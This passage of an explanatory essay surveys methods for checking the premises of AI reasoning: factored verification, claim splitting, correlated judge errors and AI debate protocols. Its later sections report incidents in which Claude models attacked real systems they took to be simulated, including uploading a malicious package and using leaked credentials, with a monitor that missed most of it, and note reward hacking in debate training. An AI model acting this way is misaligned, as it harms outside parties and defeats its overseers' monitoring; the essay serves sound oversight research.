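Multiplying the claims' probabilities is especially misleading for a chain of reasoning, because doubt about a premise also applies to every claim derived from it. Suppose a checker gives the launch date of 1990 a probability of 0.6. If the gallery opened 15 years after the launch, then "The gallery opened in 2005" and "By 2025 it had been open for 20 years" are true exactly when the launch date is correct. Each of the three claims therefore has a probability of 0.6, and so does the whole chain. The product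 is 0.216 because it counts the same doubt three times. It would be better to multiply only the probabilities of the premises and check the inferences with an entailment test.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the original answer a checker should see. In their method, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test its facts, answers them, and revises the draft. They compared four versions:

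- **Joint:** the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft.
- **Two-step:** the model answers all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft.
- **Factored:** the model answers each question in its own prompt, also without the draft.
- **Factor and revise:** the model also compares each answer with the draft before revising.

These are the results for Llama 65B. The first two columns show the share of listed items that were correct, and the third shows the share of claims in short biographies that an automated check supported.

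| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft helped in every comparison, but separating the questions from one another made little further difference. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step and factored versions kept the same number of correct names, and the factored version kept only about six more wrong names across 56 questions. In the biographies, the largest gain came from explicitly comparing the answers with the draft.

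Much of the improvement came from deleting claims. The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per Wikidata list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a much smaller share of their supported claims. Based on the published averages, factor and revise roughly halved the unsupported claims per biography, from 7.3 to 3.5, while supported claims fell only from 9.3 to 8.8.

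Separate questions work because a model can often recall a fact it got wrong in a longer answer. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked only where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. On the Wikidata task, Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. Part of that gap arises because recalling one person's birthplace is easier than thinking of people born in a given city.

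An open question such as "When did the Hubble telescope go into space?" is also a better check than "Did it go into space in 1992?", because yes-or-no questions can lead the model to agree. On the Wikipedia lists, open questions gave a precision of 22%, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions.

### Checking one claim at a time

Separate prompts cost more, so developers often put many items in one prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested how this affects the verdicts by having models grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then shuffling the items into new batches and having the models grade them again. When five models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judged harmful comments or students' short answers, 11% to 22% of their decisions changed. One correct student answer was graded "correct" on its own and "partial" in two of three batches. With four larger models, 6%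 to 15% of decisions changed.

Average accuracy hardly changed, because the shifts went in both directions. The shifts still matter to a developer who wants to know which premise is false, since the verdict on a premise may depend on the other premises in the prompt. On an easier task, judging whether reviews were positive, under 4% of decisions changed. None of the tasks involved checking facts, so the rates for premises may differ. Xie and Alanwar recommend giving ambiguous items their own prompts and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions, which avoids most of the extra computation.

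Splitting a claim can help even if one model sees all the parts. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, where strong evidence for two could hide the evidence against the third. Checking the parts separately exposed the false one, which was about the degeneration of certain nerve cells.

But the average benefit is inconsistent. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. When each part came with the evidence for the whole claim instead, splitting made a negligible difference on that dataset and lowered F1 by about 0.07 on another. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into questions made verification worse because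 some questions were not about the main point.

### A supplied source or the world

Factored verification can test whether a particular document supports a claim or whether the claim is true. George and Stuhlmüller call a claim hallucinated if the supplied source does not support it, even if other sources do. Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted to know whether the claims were true, but their checker relied on the model's memory instead of searching for evidence.

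Suppose a museum leaflet says that the gallery opened 15 years after Hubble's launch but doesn't give the launch date. A check of the launch year against the leaflet will reject both 1990 and 1992 as unsupported. If the leaflet wrongly gives 1992, the check will accept 1992 and reject 1990, which is the right result if the answer is meant to summarize the leaflet.

### Tracing a claim to the step where it entered

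Many systems now write several intermediate texts before the final one. To summarise a book, for example, a model may summarise passages, then combine those summaries in stages. VeriTrail, developed at Microsoft Research (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), checks each claim in the final text, working backwards to find where any unsupported claim entered.

For each claim, a model first reads the texts used directly to produce the final answer. It selects relevant sentences and judges whether they fully support the claim. VeriTrail then repeats this with the texts that those were produced from, working back towards the original documents. If an intermediate summary supports a claim but the texts it was produced from do not, VeriTrail flags the stage that produced the summary as the likely source of the error.

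If an intermediate summary of the museum leaflet added that Hubble went into space in 1992, and the final text concluded that the gallery opened in 2007, VeriTrail should trace the 2007 claim to that summary. It would do the same if the recalled date were correct but missing from the leaflet, so a user still has to look up the date.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from book summaries and 560 from answers based on 1,479 news articles. VeriTrail ends its search after a set number of consecutive failures. The table compares VeriTrail at two values of this limit with a method that retrieves 15 passages and judges the claim directly. All three used GPT-4o.

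| | VeriTrail, one failure | VeriTrail, three failures | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: unsupported claims caught | 86.5% | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Books: flags that were correct | 44.1% | 75.6% | 39.6% |
| Books: cost per claim | $0.90 | $1.20 | $0.12 |
| News: unsupported claims caught | 89.8% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| News: flags that were correct | 55.1% | 84.5% | 66.4% |
| News: cost per claim | $1.22 | $2.12 | $0.04 |

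Human checking cost $1.65 per claim for the books and $2.41 for the news. VeriTrail with GPT-4o was not much cheaper, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it cost $0.09 and $0.14 and still beat the other automated methods.

Tracing did not account for all of the improvement. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but replaced the model's choice of sentences with a similarity search, VeriTrail did worse than ordinary retrieval on the books at two of the three settings, though the tracing did help on the news.

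VeriTrail attributed 47% of the correctly flagged claims in the book summaries to the middle of the three summarising stages. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar breakdowns, but people did not label the stages independently, so it is unclear how often the attributions were right. The experiments also did not cover chains of thought, where the boundaries between steps are less clear.

### A cheaper checker

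HallDetect, from Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, runs on a single consumer graphics card. A language model splits the answer into at most ten claims. A much smaller model, with 435 million parameters, then compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. The score for a claim is

score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

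In the paper's example, a news article reports that a city council approved a $4.2 million rail extension, which the mayor favoured. The summary correctly states that the council approved the extension (score 0.89), but it wrongly states that the mayor opposed the plan (−0.68) and adds an underground car park that the article doesn't mention (−0.15).

HallDetect combines the scores with a geometric mean, (score₁ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n), but flags the whole answer if any score is zero or below. The geometric mean does not penalise longer answers, but it can hide an unsupported claim. If nine claims score 0.99 and an invented one scores 0.05, the mean is 0.73, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so HallDetect does not flag the answer. It would flag the answer if the invented claim scored −0.05 instead, because that score is below zero.

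On summaries of news articles, HallDetect's F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which language model split the summaries. The same small model scored 0.64 when it judged each summary as a whole, and caught only 52% of the faulty summaries. When Gemma 2 9B split the summaries, HallDetect caught 96% of the faulty ones, and 64% of its flags were correct. This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the summary, because HallDetect also splits the source.

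The F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged every summary would score 0.67 if half of them were faulty. At most 22% of HallDetect's flags on dialogue summaries were correct, and on biomedical questions HallDetect sometimes did worse than simpler methods.

HallDetect uses little compute mainly because the language model reads only the answer, not the source. Checking ten claims can still require 310 passes through the small model, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not measure running time or energy use.

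### Claims that change when they are split

A checker can only assess the claims that the splitting step gives it. For *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, researchers inspected 120 passages and found splitting problems in 11 (9%). The meaning had shifted slightly in five, the split was incomplete in three, and a pronoun no longer had a clear referent in two. Correcting the faulty splits changed the passages' scores only a little.

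Some rarer mistakes are more serious. HallDetect sometimes reports false contradictions after separating a pronoun from the name it refers to. Incomplete splitting can cause the opposite error, where a claim is wrongly accepted. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, the model tended to accept an unsplit claim when the evidence supported only part of it. VeriTrail similarly accepted the claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the evidence mentioned only the member states.

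Conditional statements are especially easy to distort by splitting. "If the launch was in 1992, the gallery opened in 2007" is true if the gallery opened 15 years after the launch. But if the launch was actually in another year, splitting the statement into "The launch was in 1992" and "The gallery opened in 2007" produces two false claims. The check would then penalise a model for asserting a premise it had marked as an assumption.

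In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prepare training data for a claim splitter by testing whether the claims follow from the question and answer, cover all the checkable facts, and make sense on their own. They include the question because many answers, such as "20 years", are incomplete without it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the parts of a claim to retrieve evidence but compares that evidence with the full claim, so that a passage is not accepted merely because it matches one part.

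These measures help, but they don't guarantee that the parts mean the same as the whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### True claims that mislead together

An answer can also mislead when every claim in it is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test of this by rearranging the events in summaries of books and television episodes. In one example, Mike's violence leads to a breakup, and Amy then goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

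FactScore, a program that checks each fact separately, could not distinguish the true versions from the altered ones. Using GPT-4o-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.64 when it read the whole text. The paper's own method, which also checks the order of events, beat the other claim-by-claim methods by at least 8 points.

Facts about different people can combine into a false biography. Chiang (2024) found in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that models sometimes merged the lives of people who share a name. Each sentence was true of someone, so FactScore overrated the biographies. When Chiang required the facts to belong to the same person, the scores of four open models fell by more than 10%.

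Separate checking can also miss bad inferences. In the chain about the black widow and the peaches, "The black widow is a spider" and "Peaches are fruit" would both pass. If an invalid chain has true premises and a true conclusion, every claim passes and the bad inference goes undetected. Factored verification is therefore better suited to checking premises, and needs an entailment check as well to cover the inferences.

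### When the checker has the same false belief

Hiding the draft from the checker does not help if the checker learned the same wrong date in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticizes Chain-of-Verification on these grounds.

Using a different model as the checker helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the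 same trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among models acting as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two such judges are each wrong 8% of the time, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.9% at 7.7 times that rate. Each judge would therefore catch only about 40% of the other's errors, despite being 92% accurate overall. These judges were comparing responses, not checking individual facts, so the figures for false premises could be different.

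Adding more judges has a similar limit. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. With a correlation of 0.56, the three frontier judges count as 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. Three matching verdicts on a launch date could therefore be little better than one.

Mixing stronger and weaker models can reduce the overlap. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best frontier models alone scored 93.3%, so adding more independent judges doesn't help much if they are often wrong.

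## Premises that no reference source can settle

A checker can look up a launch date because someone recorded it, but some premises have no record. A model may rely on a belief about its own situation ("this network is simulated"), a forecast, a new research claim, or a judgement its overseer lacks the expertise to assess. Checking each claim separately helps less when there is nothing to check it against, and the model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a source. Debate between models can expose some of these premises, but its guarantees favour arguments that hold up despite a few mistakes, and many chains of reasoning are not that robust.

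### A false belief about the model's own situation

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

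In outline, the model reasoned like this:

| Step | Claim | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | This exercise is a simulation without internet access. | False given premise |
| 2 | So this software repository is simulated. | Propagated error |
| 3 | So a malicious package uploaded here will not harm anyone. | Propagated error |

An entailment check would pass steps 2 and 3, and comparing step 1 with the prompt would not reveal the mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors failed similarly. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor caught the attack only because the model eventually wrote that it was causing harm.

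The prompt supplied the false premise, but Mythos 5 kept it despite a great deal of contrary evidence. Anthropic later showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly described only 1% as real, attributed 72% to the simulation, and didn't address the question for the other 27%. The separate copies had some advantage because Anthropic asked them directly, but that can't explain why the model attributed 72% to the simulation. The model judged the evidence better when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning, just as a checker does better when it can't see the draft answer.

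#### What changed when the premise changed

Anthropic also edited the transcripts and had the models continue from there, which is close to the experiment of correcting one premise and running the chain again. The last column shows how often the models went ahead with actions against the real target:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
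| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had a different false premise. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional one. Evidence about permission therefore made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made none.

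The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying because the model went ahead about as often when there were signs that the system was real, even though the share of continuations in which it said the system was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The false premise therefore does not fully explain the model's conduct, which Anthropic judged reckless as well as biased. Anthropic also objects to the inference that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even when the model really is in one. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test, for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

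Mythos 5 may not even have believed what it wrote. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 27% of the answers it was told would stay private and 13% of the others. Its internal activations also showed weak signs of unstated doubt. A premise checker can assess only the claim the model writes down, and the model may be acting on a different one.

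### Examining a premise by debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One model defends an answer, and another attacks the claim that seems weakest. The first model supports that claim with smaller ones, the second attacks one of those, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle. The judge has to assess only one branch of the argument.

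In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step and cites the documentation for a library it uses. The critic replies that the installed version of the library differs from the documented one. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program. If the critic is right, the debate has exposed the defender's false premise that the documentation describes the installed version.

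Debate could also have helped with the simulated network. For instance, the internal research model found that a security certificate exactly matched a genuine one, and an opponent could have insisted on that point. But the people running the exercise also believed it had no internet access, so a judge who relied on that belief instead of testing the connection would have sided with the wrong model.

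### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater can attack the weakest claim only if it knows which claim that is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

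Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, and whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater uses a quick test, which shows that such factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.
3. So it has none.

The inference is valid and at least one premise is false. But an opponent who could always identify a false premise could use the answers to find the factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

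Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected several useful false premises.

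Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary claims and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 98% chance of finding no error. The honest debater can say only that each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true. Multiplying those probabilities, as factored verification does, gives

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

although the argument is certainly unsound. The calculation goes wrong because it treats the errors as independent.

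Rejecting every long argument would not solve the problem, because honest arguments can be just as long. A dishonest opponent can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge again sees a series of claims that look correct. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the right side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

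Long experience with similar cases may give an expert good reason to be 90% confident in an answer, but the expert may be unable to turn that experience into steps that a layperson can check. The same could be true of a model that has learned useful patterns from data.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its answer into claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then chooses a claim, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and splits it further. A person judges the final claim. In each round, the prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of an inconsistency in the estimates, and more points for a larger inconsistency.

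Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error is about 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little, even though the estimator never finds the false claim.

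#### The assumptions

For an honest prover to win, it must know the right answer to every claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each claim's answer is changed with a probability of at most ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug have found, and two thirds found that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its q premises to be true, ρ is q, because one error is enough to overturn it. Many chains of thought work this way. The museum calculation, for example, needs both the launch date and the 15 years.

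An estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments, but a true answer may lose if the prover has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intended this, since the method cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. It assumes that human judgement of the final claims is correct, which would have been false in the cybersecurity exercises if the judge had believed the prompt. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, about a billion for ten claims, so each round can have only a few claims. The first version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the authors have since corrected.

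#### A simpler protocol

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove the restriction to averages. Their second debater may object that an argument depends too heavily on single claims, in which case the first debater loses. Otherwise, it picks a claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If the original answer is false and the debate has d rounds, then

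P(catching the error) ≥ 1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a false answer in one run is at least 1 in 64. About 190 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time, even if each round had 99 claims and the full argument had nearly a million. But if someone argues that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and only 50 do, one bad paper reverses the result, and the opponent can object.

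Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better in this setting if it can only ask people for their verdicts. The obstacle is therefore partly in the argument itself, and even a better debater would need another source of information to remove it.

### Experiments with debate

The two protocol papers contain proofs but no experiments. The largest relevant training experiment uses a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version and also saw a critic's objections in the other.

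| Training signal | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. Without it, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, and accuracy fell. But the critic had to keep its objections short. Without a word limit, they grew longer and the critic won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment does not show how many false premises the critic found.

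The choice of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. These figures do not adjust for what the judges believed beforehand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four worked less well as the overseen model grew stronger.

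### Looking for an observation that would settle it

When argument cannot settle a premise, an overseer can ask what observation would distinguish it from its negation. For the simulated network, Bayes' rule gives

odds of "real" after = odds before × P(observation | real) / P(observation | simulated)

In five places, Mythos 5 responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Because success at such a step is about equally likely in both cases, it barely changes the odds. For a better test, an operator could post a random six-digit code on a public web page and request the page from inside the exercise. A sealed simulation would return the right code only about once in a million attempts.

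It helps to decide before a test what each result would mean, and to have someone else interpret the result. The internal research model tested its surroundings at length. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that the internet was simulated, although a separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence pointed the other way.

The same approach works for other premises without a reference source, though the observation may take longer:

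| Premise | Observation that would help | Limit until then |
|---|---|---|
| Demand will double next year. | Orders over the next three months | Buy stock for one quarter |
| A new compound blocks an enzyme. | A repeat by a laboratory that does not know which samples contain it | Give it to no patients |
| A software change is safe, according to an expert. | A test that should fail if the expert is wrong | Run the change on a copy of the system |

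Three months of orders cannot prove a one-year forecast, so the limit should loosen gradually. Even a small chance that a premise is false can justify a limit if the action could do serious harm. At one point, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 2% or less without new evidence.

Written limits may lose their effect over a long chain. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, the model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Giving a model a permitted way to stop can help. When the instructions allowed the internal research model to end an impossible task without penalty, it abandoned its task every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone offline. Anthropic believes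 none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.
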